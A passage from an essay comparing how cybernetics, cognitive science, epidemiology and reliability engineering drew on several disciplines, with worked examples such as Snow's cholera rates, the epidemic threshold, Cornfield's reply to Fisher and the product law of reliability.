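Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, argues that the Macy group never became a coherent body and that its members, among them mathematicians and psychologists, kept their original disciplines. He also thinks they added little to the ideas of the 1942 meeting beyond a name and some information theory. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from within a society that exists to promote cybernetics. McCulloch struggled to summarize what the ten conferences had agreed, and settled for saying that members had got to know each other and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

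The Ratio Club was short-lived, but its members had distinguished careers in other disciplines. According to Husbands and Holland, at least 12 of the 21 members became professors, in subjects including physiology, zoology, astronomy, statistics and psychology. None of the posts they describe was in cybernetics. The club trained no students, and its rules required any member who became a professor to resign.

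The case that cybernetics succeeded rests on its influence on later work. According to Whitaker, Heims presents the Macy group as ancestors of postwar American social science, while Dupuy presents cybernetics as the forerunner of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. Westcott became a professor of control systems, and his team built economic models that the British Treasury used. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, whom the Ratio Club's members revered, had argued in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to predict events. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, an early landmark of AI research, took up the same idea. Holland and Husbands (2011) add in *The origins of British cybernetics* that the Macy group spread its ideas through published transcripts, while the Ratio Club spread its ideas through its members' own research.

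These judgements are compatible, since an idea can flourish in several disciplines without its own department. The meetings' contribution is harder to judge. Ashby's paper, Craik's book and Wiener and Rosenblueth's paper all appeared between 1940 and 1943, before either group existed, and Bates deliberately chose people who already had the ideas. Much of the useful mixing in Britain had probably happened earlier, when biologists and engineers worked on the same radar sets and gun controls.

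### Cognitive science and the growth of one discipline

Cognitive science acquired the institutions that cybernetics lacked. The field brings together psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists to study the mind. According to Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Wiener's book was among the works that inspired young psychologists at Harvard before the field had a name. The field's founders started a journal, *Cognitive Science*, in 1977 and a society in 1979. Two of the journal's four founders came from AI and two from psychology.

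Forty years later, Núñez and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, concluded that the mixture had failed to become a coherent field. They examined where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, which journals it cited and was cited by, what cognitive science professors had trained in, and what their departments taught. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, quotes the main figures. More than half of the authors' affiliations were with psychology departments, compared with 8.5% for computer science, 7% for neuroscience, 3% for philosophy and 1% for anthropology. Between 2000 and 2014, the number of journals closely linked to *Cognitive Science* by citation fell by 23%.

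According to Bender's summary in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019), doctoral programmes in cognitive science had no faculty trained in anthropology and no compulsory course in it, and their curricula had little in common across universities. The field had therefore lost much of its disciplinary mix without gaining a shared core.

Hardly anyone who replied disputed that psychology was dominant. In 1998, Schunn, Crowley and Okada had already found that psychology and computer science dominated the journal and the society's annual meeting. Gentner's count of authors showed psychology rising from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. The rise seems to have stopped, according to figures Gentner takes from a companion article, Cooper's *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (2019). Authors could assign a submission to several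 fields. The share assigned to psychology fell slightly, from 78.0% in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, while the share assigned to AI or computer science fell much further, from 25.3% to 11.6%. Gentner suggests that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about how minds work.

The replies mostly objected to the word "failed". Cooper argues that many early researchers never intended to create a unified discipline. Gentner asked two of the journal's founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins, and both agreed with Cooper, though they were recalling their intentions some forty years later. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, also faults the citation analysis for using a method that always arranges journals as branches of a tree, which is a poor fit for a field with links in many directions. Schunn adds that physics, with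 its settled textbooks, is the wrong standard for such a young subject. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, and French (2019), in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, both say the field is thriving.

Coltheart goes further and defends psychology's dominance. He points out that an author's department does not show what a paper draws on. He read all 131 papers in the journal's 2021 volume and judged that every one used findings from cognitive psychology, while 77 (59%) also drew on at least one other discipline. Linguistics came next, in 38 papers, and anthropology last, in six. This is better evidence about content than a count of affiliations, but Coltheart, himself a psychologist, made all the judgements alone. He also holds that research without cognitive psychology is not cognitive science, so his definition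 guarantees psychology a central place.

Psychology's dominance may have had ordinary causes. Gentner complains that reviewers insisted on experiments with human subjects, a requirement that suits psychologists and deters people who build computer simulations. Bender notes that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology. Editors who rely on submissions will find it hard to keep a balance. At the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, editors seek out work from beyond the mainstream. Bender found anthropological themes or methods in 55 of the 442 themed contributions from its first ten years, or 12%. That figure comes from a search of titles and keywords, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% of affiliations in the older journal, but it suggests that editors can widen a field's mix by seeking out contributors.

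## Epidemiology: medicine takes in statistics

Unlike the cyberneticians, epidemiologists shared a task from the start, finding out what causes diseases and how to prevent them. Most of the field's British founders also belonged to one profession. William Farr, John Snow, Anderson McKendrick, Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) and Richard Doll all trained as doctors. The exceptions were Austin Bradford Hill, who had a degree in economics, and William Kermack, a chemist. The doctors took their statistical methods from outside medicine, mostly by learning the methods themselves.

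### Snow and the water companies

Civil registration of deaths in England began in 1837, and Farr turned the records into statistics at the General Register Office. *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* (Farewell and Johnson, 2010) names the French physicians Pinel and Louis among Farr's influences. Snow, a London physician and anaesthetist, used Farr's records to test his idea that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the excretions of earlier patients, carried by dirty hands or drinking water. He reasoned that patients must have swallowed the cause because the disease began in the gut.

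Two companies supplied most of south London's water. Both had drawn it from stretches of the Thames that contained the city's sewage, but after the 1849 epidemic the Lambeth Company moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, where the water was clean. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company stayed at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so both had laid pipes in many streets, and next-door neighbours often drank different water. Each company served rich and poor. About 300,000 people therefore fell into two groups that differed, as far as Snow could tell, only in their water.

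When cholera returned in July 1854, Snow went to the houses where people had died and found out who supplied them. He did not rely on the residents' word. As Snow, in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, explains, he looked for receipts and tested the water for salt, because in the dry weather sea water was reaching far up the Thames. Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, and Lambeth's less than one. From late August, Farr had the district registrars record the water supply for each death. Dividing the deaths by the number of people each company supplied (266,516 for Southwark and Vauxhall, 173,748 for Lambeth) gives these rates:

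| Period of the 1854 epidemic | Deaths, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths, Lambeth | Deaths per 100,000, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 100,000, Lambeth | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 weeks | 286 | 14 | 107 | 8 | 13.3 |
| Next 3 weeks | 977 | 84 | 367 | 48 | 7.6 |
| Last 10 weeks | 2,443 | 313 | 916 | 180 | 5.1 |
| Whole epidemic | 4,267 | 473 | 1,601 | 272 | 5.9 |

The totals for the whole epidemic include 623 deaths for which nobody had identified the water supplier. Snow divided these between the two companies in proportion to the known cases. The falling ratio fits his theory, because as the epidemic grew, more people would have caught cholera from relatives and neighbours, whichever company supplied their water.

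An official inquiry found a smaller difference, 125 deaths per 10,000 against 37, or about 3.4 to 1. Its staff had compared lists of addresses without visiting the houses, and Snow pointed out that many houses had no number, or one that kept changing. Such mistakes shrink the ratio even if they are equally likely for both companies. If the staff had assigned 5% of each company's deaths to the other, about 213 deaths would have moved to Lambeth and only 24 from Lambeth to the other company. Lambeth's rate would have risen from 27 to 38 per 10,000, and the ratio would have fallen from 5.9 to 4.

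Snow's cholera research was a major success with almost no disciplinary mix. Snow, his assistant Whiting, and Farr were all medical men. The idea came from knowledge of the disease, and the mathematics required only division. Snow did need the government's register of deaths, which came from outside medicine.

### The threshold of an epidemic

Doctors also began the mathematical study of how epidemics grow. Ronald Ross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on malaria, argued that the disease would die out below a critical threshold. In 1927 McKendrick and Kermack extended the idea to infectious diseases in general. *Mathematical epidemiology* credits the whole approach to public health physicians rather than mathematicians, though it wrongly counts Kermack as a physician.

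In the simplest version of their model, S people can still catch the disease, I people are infected, and the rest have recovered or died. Each day

new infections = β × S × I

recoveries and deaths = γ × I

where β measures how easily the disease spreads and γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. The number of infected people grows when the first quantity is larger than the second. Dividing both by I, and then by β, gives the condition

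S > γ / β

In a town of 10,000 people where nobody is immune, with β = 0.00005 and γ = 0.2, an infection lasts five days on average, and the epidemic grows while more than 0.2 / 0.00005 = 4,000 people can still catch the disease. On the first day, ten infected people cause 10 × 10,000 × 0.00005 = 5 new infections while two recover. When only 4,000 people can still catch the disease, ten infected people cause two new infections a day while two recover, and below that number the epidemic shrinks. Vaccinating a little over 6,000 people beforehand would have prevented the epidemic and protected the other 4,000 without vaccinating them. Without any vaccination, people infected at the peak go on to infect others, but about 1,070 people in the model never catch the disease.

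Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with deaths from plague in Bombay in 1905–06. Their fitted formula, reproduced in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, gives weekly deaths as 890 sech²(0.2t − 3.4), which rises to a single peak of 890 in week 17. The fit is weak evidence for the model, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many single-peaked curves, and because bubonic plague spreads mainly through rats and their fleas, which the model leaves out. The threshold result has lasted better than this fit. According to *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology*, mathematicians and statisticians came to dominate this branch of the field, and the British mathematicians Maurice Bartlett and Norman Bailey were especially influential from the 1950s to the 1970s. These outsiders took over a problem that doctors had already put into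 mathematical form.

### How statistics became routine

Greenwood was the son and grandson of general practitioners and studied medicine because his family expected it. When illness kept him from examinations for a year, he read a book on the philosophy of science by Karl Pearson, the mathematician who led the development of applied statistics in Britain. Greenwood wrote to Pearson for advice and published a paper on the weights of human organs in Pearson's journal in 1904. After qualifying, he spent a year on Pearson's statistics course while working part-time in the family practice.

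According to Farewell and Johnson's *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)* (2015), Greenwood set up the first department of medical statistics, at the London Hospital, in 1908 and gave the first lectures on the subject in 1909. The department closed in 1911. By then he had moved to a similar department at the Lister Institute, a medical research centre, and that department lasted nine years. In 1927 the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine appointed him to its new chair in epidemiology and vital statistics.

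The government's Medical Research Committee, later the Medical Research Council (MRC), had made statistics one of its four founding departments. John Brownlee, another doctor and a better mathematician than Greenwood, ran it and kept mostly to his own research. Greenwood chaired a separate committee that advised the MRC's other researchers. Researchers sent the committee drafts of their reports and often revised them after its statisticians checked the analysis. This probably did as much as any lecture to make statistics routine, because doctors had to deal with it to get their own work published. When Brownlee died in 1927, the MRC put both groups under Greenwood.

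Many clinicians had resisted statistics. Pearson's attacks had divided the profession, and Greenwood had quarrelled publicly with the bacteriologist Almroth Wright over the opsonic index, a measure of how well a patient's blood helps white cells to destroy bacteria. Farewell and Johnson think that doctors listened to Greenwood more readily than to Pearson because he was medically qualified, although he also needed powerful friends. One of them, the physiologist Leonard Hill, remarked that Greenwood would "never be any use as a doctor" and gave him his first research post.

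Leonard Hill's son, Austin Bradford Hill, took a degree in economics after tuberculosis ended his service in the First World War. Greenwood helped him get an MRC grant to study why so many young adults were dying in rural England, and he attended Pearson's course while working on the study. He joined Greenwood's department and taught medical students there. In 1937 he wrote 17 articles on statistics for *The Lancet*. The articles became a textbook with 12 editions over 54 years, and Hill told doctors in the preface that they had to know some statistics themselves. Two of his colleagues, Hilda Woods and William Russell, had published a similar book in 1931 that few people now remember. The leading British post in medical statistics went to an economist in 1946, when Hill succeeded Greenwood as professor and as director of the MRC's unit.

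### Fisher and the smoking studies

By the late 1940s British deaths from lung cancer had risen steeply, and Hill's unit was looking for the cause. Doll and Hill (1950) initially suspected both smoking and air pollution from cars, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. The existing evidence was limited. In one German study from 1939, only three of 86 male patients with lung cancer were non-smokers. Doll and Hill compared patients with and without lung cancer, and concluded that smoking was an important cause.

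Other researchers followed smokers and non-smokers over time. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, reported one such study, in which yearly lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people were 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

The most famous opponent was the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of experiments. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, collected letters in which he had accused the MRC's unit of treating a correlation almost as if it proved causation. He suggested instead that the early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or that some people might have genes that made them likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

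Fisher had some data for the second idea. In German records of male twins, 24% of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher then produced British data on identical twins, most of them women. Of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar smoking habits, compared with 21 of the 26 pairs raised together. This answered the critic well, but it showed only that genes influence smoking. Fisher had no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer.

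Fisher also noted that lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled, and that lung cancer was increasing faster in men even though smoking had increased more among women. Both facts seemed to count against smoking as a cause. The second is much weaker evidence if cancer takes decades to develop, and Fisher himself described the supposed effect as coming "after a long interval". He consulted for the tobacco manufacturers, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but does not make them wrong.

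Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues published the main reply in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p of smokers and a share q of non-smokers carry the gene, then

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = (1 + p(r − 1)) / (1 + q(r − 1))

If 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry the gene, and it makes cancer ten times as likely, the ratio is 6.4 / 2.8, or about 2.3. A gene that increased the risk further would raise the ratio, but never above p / q, which here is 3. Smokers in fact had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, at most 11% of non-smokers could. For heavy smokers, whose risk Cornfield's group put at about 60 times that of non-smokers,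 the gene would have to be 60 times as common. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the group as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, judges that Cornfield's group could not fully refute every objection but showed that the alternatives were much less likely. Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, suspected that the studies had started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but it widened. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives more weight to the rise in lung cancer over a few decades, which was too fast for genetic change to explain. Fisher had answered that the gene he proposed was meant to explain only the difference between smokers and non-smokers.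 He therefore needed a separate cause for the rise, while smoking could explain both.

Fisher was partly right about the genes. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that researchers have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and, separately, lung cancer. At a given level of smoking, two copies of the variant raise the odds of lung cancer by a factor of about 1.7, which is far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

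Fisher's opponents in the dispute came from both medicine and statistics. They included a doctor writing in the *British Medical Journal*, an economist who had become a statistician, and Cornfield, who according to Zwahlen had no degree in statistics and little formal training in it. By then medicine had absorbed enough statistics for its own researchers to argue with the leading statistician of the day and win.

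### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The United States set up its Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) in 1951, when the Korean War raised fears of biological warfare. The service trains officers for two years by sending them to investigate outbreaks. Its first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, according to CDC, the federal public health agency that runs it. Military obligations may partly explain this mix. Malcolm Denley, a member of that class, recalled in an interview for Global Health Chronicles that he joined to meet his.

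The recent classes look very different, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* and CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026).

| Class | Officers | Physicians | Doctoral scientists | Veterinarians | Nurses | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 23 | 22 (96%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 86 | 23 (27%) | 42 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 29 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
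| 2025 | 47 | 15 (32%) | 23 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | 40 | 9 (23%) | 26 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Physicians made up about a quarter of the four recent classes, and doctoral scientists more than half. The EIS is small and selective, so the share of physicians among all American epidemiologists may have changed by a different amount. But it feeds the wider profession, and more than a third of current state epidemiologists are former EIS officers.

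Variety has grown since 1951, but disparity has grown less than the table suggests, because many of the doctoral scientists took their degrees in epidemiology or public health, which doctors had helped to establish as disciplines. A few came from more distant fields, such as anthropology and zoology in the class of 2025 and geography in the class of 2026. Ten of the 15 physicians in the class of 2025 also had a master's degree in public health. A good part of the change is therefore professionalization, with the field's own graduates taking places that once went to doctors.

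Other countries have kept different mixes. *Experience of 16 years and its associated challenges* lists South Korea's 255 field epidemiology officers from 1999 to 2015 by medical specialty. In Brazil's basic-level programme, nursing is the most common background, according to *EpiSUS 25 years*. The differences probably have as much to do with who is available and who is allowed to apply as with any theory of what the work needs.

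### Was a broad mix necessary?

Epidemiology counts strongly against the claim that a safety-critical field needs founders from many disciplines. In 1955, four years after the EIS began with a class made up almost entirely of doctors, its officers led the work that traced 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccine from a single manufacturer. Doctors also had the trust of other doctors and access to patients and hospital records, all of which outsiders would have struggled to get. Greenwood's medical degree gave him this kind of access, much as working at Coastal Command did for Blackett.

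The case better supports a narrower claim, that a field needs whichever method its experts lack. Pearson's statistics came from outside medicine and reached Greenwood and Hill well before the smoking studies. But medicine needed only one distant discipline, and learned it largely through a course and some textbooks. Hill is the best argument for recruiting people as well as borrowing methods. Greenwood, despite his statistical training, thought it was enough for a clinical trial to give the treatments to alternate patients. Hill moved to allocating them at random, which stops doctors from predicting, and so influencing, who gets which treatment. He may have done so because of his different training, or only because he belonged to the next generation.

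Relying on one profession may also have slowed epidemiology down. Greenwood discovered Pearson's work in about 1900, but Britain had no professor of epidemiology until 1927, and two of Greenwood's departments closed before then. Operations research groups hired mathematicians and had results within months, although they worked under wartime pressure and used statistical methods that were already mature.

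An outsider's eminence did not make up for a poor comparison either. In 1976 the surgeon Ewan Cameron and the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, compared 100 terminal cancer patients who had taken large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who had not. Zhang and Small recount that the first group survived about 210 days on average and the second about 50. William DeWys, who ran clinical investigations for the National Cancer Institute's therapy programme, found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in their disease than the comparison patients. In later randomised trials, the vitamin made no difference to survival.

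## Reliability engineering: from repeated failures to a mathematics of failure

Reliability engineers started with as clear a task as epidemiologists did, but no existing profession was responsible for it. The people who built the field in the 1940s and 1950s had trained in physics, engineering and mathematics. In the United States, their main customer was the Department of Defense, whose electronics kept failing.

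### Tubes, radar and missiles

Electronic equipment of the 1940s ran on vacuum tubes, glass devices with a hot filament that could burn out like a light bulb. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook for military designers, reports how unreliable this equipment was. During the Second World War, up to 60% of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and up to half of the equipment and spares in storage became unusable before installation. Bomber electronics barely ran 20 hours without trouble. In 1949, about 70% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly.

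Engineers mostly blamed the tubes. According to Henney and colleagues, tube replacements outnumbered all others by five to one, and I-Connect007's *Reliability Testing and Statistics* repeats that ratio. But the counts seem to come from samples of different sizes. Crews replaced about 180,000 tubes in 4,000 pieces of equipment, and about 37,000 other parts in 1,850 pieces. That is about 45 tubes and 20 other parts per piece, or about 2.25 to one.

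Missiles were harder to fix, because nobody could repair one in flight and few came back for inspection. Carhart reports in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (1952) that only two of Germany's first 18 V-2 rockets succeeded. The Germans made some 62,000 changes during production, and 75 to 80% of the rockets fired in combat worked. After the war, the Americans fired 68 captured V-2s. Of these, 36 failed, and the Americans established the cause of only six of the failures.

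From 1951, the services also sent laboratories tubes that repair crews had removed. By August 1954 researchers at Cornell University had received about 100,000 of them and found no defect in roughly 30% of those they tested, so crews had been discarding tubes that still worked. Bell Telephone Laboratories examined 1,763 other parts, traced about equal shares of the failures to operating conditions, manufacturing and design, and could not explain 15%. Better manufacturing alone would therefore not have prevented most of these failures.

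### Who brought which method

*Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* argues that statistics and mass production made the field possible, and that the unreliable vacuum tube hastened its arrival. The main methods came from people with these backgrounds:

| Founder | Background | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Shewhart | Physics | Charts that separate ordinary variation in a factory's output from a fault worth investigating |
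| Harold Dodge | Electrical engineering | Rules for accepting or rejecting a batch after testing a sample |
| Robert Lusser | Aircraft engineering | Calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts |
| Waloddi Weibull | Engineering | Statistics of the strength and lifetime of materials |
| Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel | Mathematics and statistics | Estimating average lifetimes from tests that stop early |
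| Z. W. Birnbaum | Mathematics | Theory of systems with complicated arrangements of parts |
| Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan | Statistics | General theory of ageing, maintenance and spares |

All of them used mathematics, so their disciplines differed much less than those in Blackett's sections or at the Macy conferences. They also arrived at different times. Shewhart and Dodge developed quality control before the war, but according to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), industry made little use of it until the war began. Birnbaum, Barlow and Proschan did their best-known work on reliability in the 1960s, after the Defense Department had adopted numerical requirements and tests, so their theory can't explain the field's early progress.

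Lusser's role is less certain. He was an aircraft designer who had worked on the V-1 flying bomb from the start. Høyland and Rausand wrongly describe him as a mathematician whom Wernher von Braun's group called in to rescue it; von Braun ran the rival V-2 programme. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, adds that Lusser's law may rest on earlier V-1 work by a colleague, Erich Pieruschka.

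Weibull reached similar mathematics by studying why pieces of the same material break at different loads. He treated a solid as a chain that breaks when its weakest link does. If each of n links survives a load with probability s, the whole chain survives with probability sⁿ. In 1951 he applied the distribution he had built on this idea to data ranging from the strength of cotton fibres to the fatigue life of steel.

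### The product law

Parts are in series if the system fails whenever any one of them fails. Suppose the first part works throughout a flight with probability r₁ and the second with probability r₂. If their failures are independent, both work with probability r₁ × r₂. Each further part multiplies the result again, so for n parts the system's reliability is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If all the parts are equally reliable, this becomes R = rⁿ. A system of 400 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, works about 1.8% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). For the system to work 90% of the time, each part needs a reliability of 0.9^(1/400) ≈ 0.99974, or about one failure in 3,800 flights. A part that fails once in 100 flights fails about 38 times as often as that, even though it may look good on a test bench.

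Every part in this system is equally good, so an engineer who looked only for the weakest part would miss the problem. Høyland and Rausand report that American manufacturers first tried to improve individual parts, probably without much systematic analysis of the whole system. Better parts help, but the product law shows how much better they have to be.

The law also magnifies errors in the estimates of part reliability. In a system with 10,000 parts in series, a part reliability of 0.9999 gives the system a 37% chance of working, while 0.999 gives it less than one chance in 20,000. Lusser later joined von Braun's group in Huntsville, Alabama, and used such calculations to predict that the group's plans to reach the Moon would fail. According to Jones, pessimistic figures for the parts had made the estimate of Apollo's chances far too low, and NASA then gave numerical reliability analysis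 less weight.

### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers can also improve reliability by adding a spare. In Carhart's example, a guidance system fails a quarter of the time. If a missile carries two, and the second takes over when the first fails, the missile loses guidance only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so reliability rises from 75% to 94% without better parts. The device that switches between the two systems must also work, and the spare adds cost and weight.

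The calculation breaks down if one cause can disable both systems. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails with probability 0.01. If one failure in ten comes from something that stops both, such as a flood, the probability of losing both is about

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both pumps, and the second is the probability that they fail separately. Assuming independence gives 0.0001, so the real risk is about eleven times as high. Moving one pump to higher ground would reduce the risk more than adding a third pump in the same room, which would nearly eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged.

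Apollo 13 had two oxygen tanks. Before the flight, technicians ran a heater in one of them at 65 volts, although its safety switches were designed for 28. The switches fused shut, and the tank overheated, which damaged the insulation on a fan's wires. When the crew started the fans in space, a short circuit set the insulation on fire. The tank burst and damaged the other one, and the crew lost the oxygen in both. Multiplying the two tanks' small failure probabilities would have badly understated the risk of losing both.

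Shared causes have the opposite effect on parts in series. If overheating tends to destroy several parts of the same missile at once, the failures are concentrated in fewer missiles, and more missiles work than the product law predicts.

### How the Defense Department made a field

*Military System Reliability* (Spiegel and Bennett, 1960) lists seven Defense Department committees that worked on reliability between 1943 and 1957, beginning with one on vacuum tubes. The most influential was the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), founded in August 1952, which brought together representatives of government and industry. Its chairman, L. M. Clement, also chaired the electronics manufacturers' own committee on reliability. A group that preceded AGREE had recommended that the services set numerical reliability requirements, collect better failure data and test new equipment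 before full production.

Histories of the field, including IEEE's *Reliability Engineering*, treat AGREE's 1957 report as a landmark. It explained how to state reliability as a number and how to test whether equipment achieved it. The usual number was the mean time between failures,

θ = total operating hours / number of failures

If the failure rate is constant, the probability that equipment survives t hours is e^(−t/θ), where θ is the mean time to failure. Bomber electronics with a mean time to failure of 20 hours would get through a ten-hour mission 61% of the time, since e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

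Epstein and Sobel showed in the 1950s how to estimate mean life, θ, without waiting for every item on test to fail. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 tubes and stops at the fifth failure, with failures at 40, 110, 180, 240 and 300 hours. The five failed tubes ran for a total of 870 hours, and the other 15 ran for 300 hours each, or 4,500 in total. Dividing the combined 5,370 hours by five failures gives a mean life of 1,074 hours, more than three times the length of the test. The method assumes that an old tube is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

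Military buyers wrote such tests into their specifications. The Navy's *MIL-C-18244A(WEP)* required manufacturers to test production samples against a stated mean time between failures, with rules for acceptance and rejection. A later specification, *MIL-W-85057 (AS)*, specified 1,800 hours and set a minimum of 900. Both sides can calculate the risk of a wrong decision before signing the contract. Suppose the buyer runs 20 sets for 900 hours each, repairs them as they fail, and accepts the equipment if there are no more than 14 failures. Equipment that averages 1,800 hours between failures would fail ten times on average and pass about 92% of the time, while equipment that averages 900 hours would fail 20 times on average and pass about 10% of the time.

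The same specification required an operating life of 10,000 hours. A 900-hour test provides little evidence about the later years unless the failure rate stays constant, so the statisticians' assumption that it did had large practical consequences.

By 1964 reliability had become a job with its own methods and meetings. The military and industry held their *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* in February 1960. Spiegel and Bennett published their history in the *IRE Transactions on Reliability and Quality Control* that same year, three years before the date Høyland and Rausand give for the field's first journal. In 1964 the Air Force issued Allen, Barton and colleagues' *Handbook for Reliability and Maintainability Monitors*, a guide for staff who monitored contractors' work.

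It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this work. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* reports that bomber electronics went from 20 hours of trouble-free operation to more than 950. But engineers had replaced most tubes with transistors, and the tubes had also improved greatly. History of Information's *More Reliable Vacuum Tubes Designed for Digital Circuits are Produced* reports that by the late 1950s, special small tubes could last hundreds of thousands of hours if operators ran them gently. Electronics specialists might have achieved much of the improvement without Lusser or the statisticians.

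There is a stronger case that the mix of disciplines mattered for the reliability contracts. A buyer cannot enforce a reliability requirement without a way to measure it, and the people who designed radar sets did not usually know how to plan a statistical test. The Defense Department supplied the money and could make suppliers accept the result, but its data were incomplete. An early Navy study used nearly 30,000 failure reports, which repair crews had filed voluntarily and which covered perhaps 2 or 3% of the failures.

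### The dispute over prediction handbooks

Designers also wanted to predict reliability before they had anything to test. The standard method came from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, which gave a base failure rate for each type of part and factors to adjust it for temperature, quality, surroundings and so on. Designers multiplied each part's base rate by its factors, then added up the results.

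*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, argues that the handbook's prediction method is beyond repair. It cites an Army study in which predicted times between failures exceeded the demonstrated times by factors of 1.2 to 218. Some other predictions were too low. An aircraft yaw damper, for example, lasted about 12 times as long between failures as predicted. When users extended an early version of the handbook to a new memory chip, the predicted mean time between failures was 13 seconds.

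One problem was that electronics changed faster than the handbook. The method also focused on parts, but parts caused only 22% and 16% of electronic system failures in two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite. Design, manufacturing, software and management caused many of the rest. The failure rate of real components also changes with age, because weak ones fail early and heat, vibration and wear eventually damage the survivors.

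Specialists in the "physics of failure" had studied these processes since at least 1962. They identify the physical process that will break a part, such as solder cracking as it heats and cools, and calculate how long that will take. The handbook's editors rejected their models as too complex. The field's main customer often required the handbook in contracts, so companies had little reason to use anything else. This is partly why the field continued to rely on an older statistical method even though it had people with the relevant training.

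Defenders of the handbook accused some early critics of manipulating data but, according to Peter and colleagues, offered no analysis to support the charge. A better defence is that a constant failure rate can describe a large machine even if it doesn't describe each part. Henney and colleagues had already observed that complex equipment with many causes of failure seemed to follow this pattern. By the 1990s one defender had conceded that the handbook was not meant to predict reliability in the field. The Army study found that engineers could not rely on its predictions to compare systems either.

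The critics have an interest in the dispute, since they work at a University of Maryland centre associated with the physics-of-failure approach. Gaonkar (2021), whose thesis Pecht and Das supervised, makes a similar objection to FIDES, a newer European handbook. Physics-of-failure models also need detailed information about materials and use, and many of them are difficult to combine into a prediction for a whole system. But outside organisations have reached similar conclusions about the older handbook. General Motors stopped using it in 1996, and the Army later barred it from requests for bids.

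### Accidents in which every part works

Software makes the usual calculations harder to apply. Coppola (1984) already noted growing concern about it in *Reliability engineering of electronic equipment a historical perspective*. A program doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second copy offers no protection against them. Separately written programs offer less protection than one might hope. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written independently, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent.

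Leveson, a computer scientist who works on aerospace safety at MIT, later criticized reliability engineering more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components interact in a way the designers did not foresee. Making each component more reliable would not prevent such an accident.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and that the software treated it as contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early. The legs could be expected to produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements. The likely fault was therefore a missing requirement, which the product law does not account for.

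A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a railway signal that turns red whenever it develops a fault and so stops trains unnecessarily.

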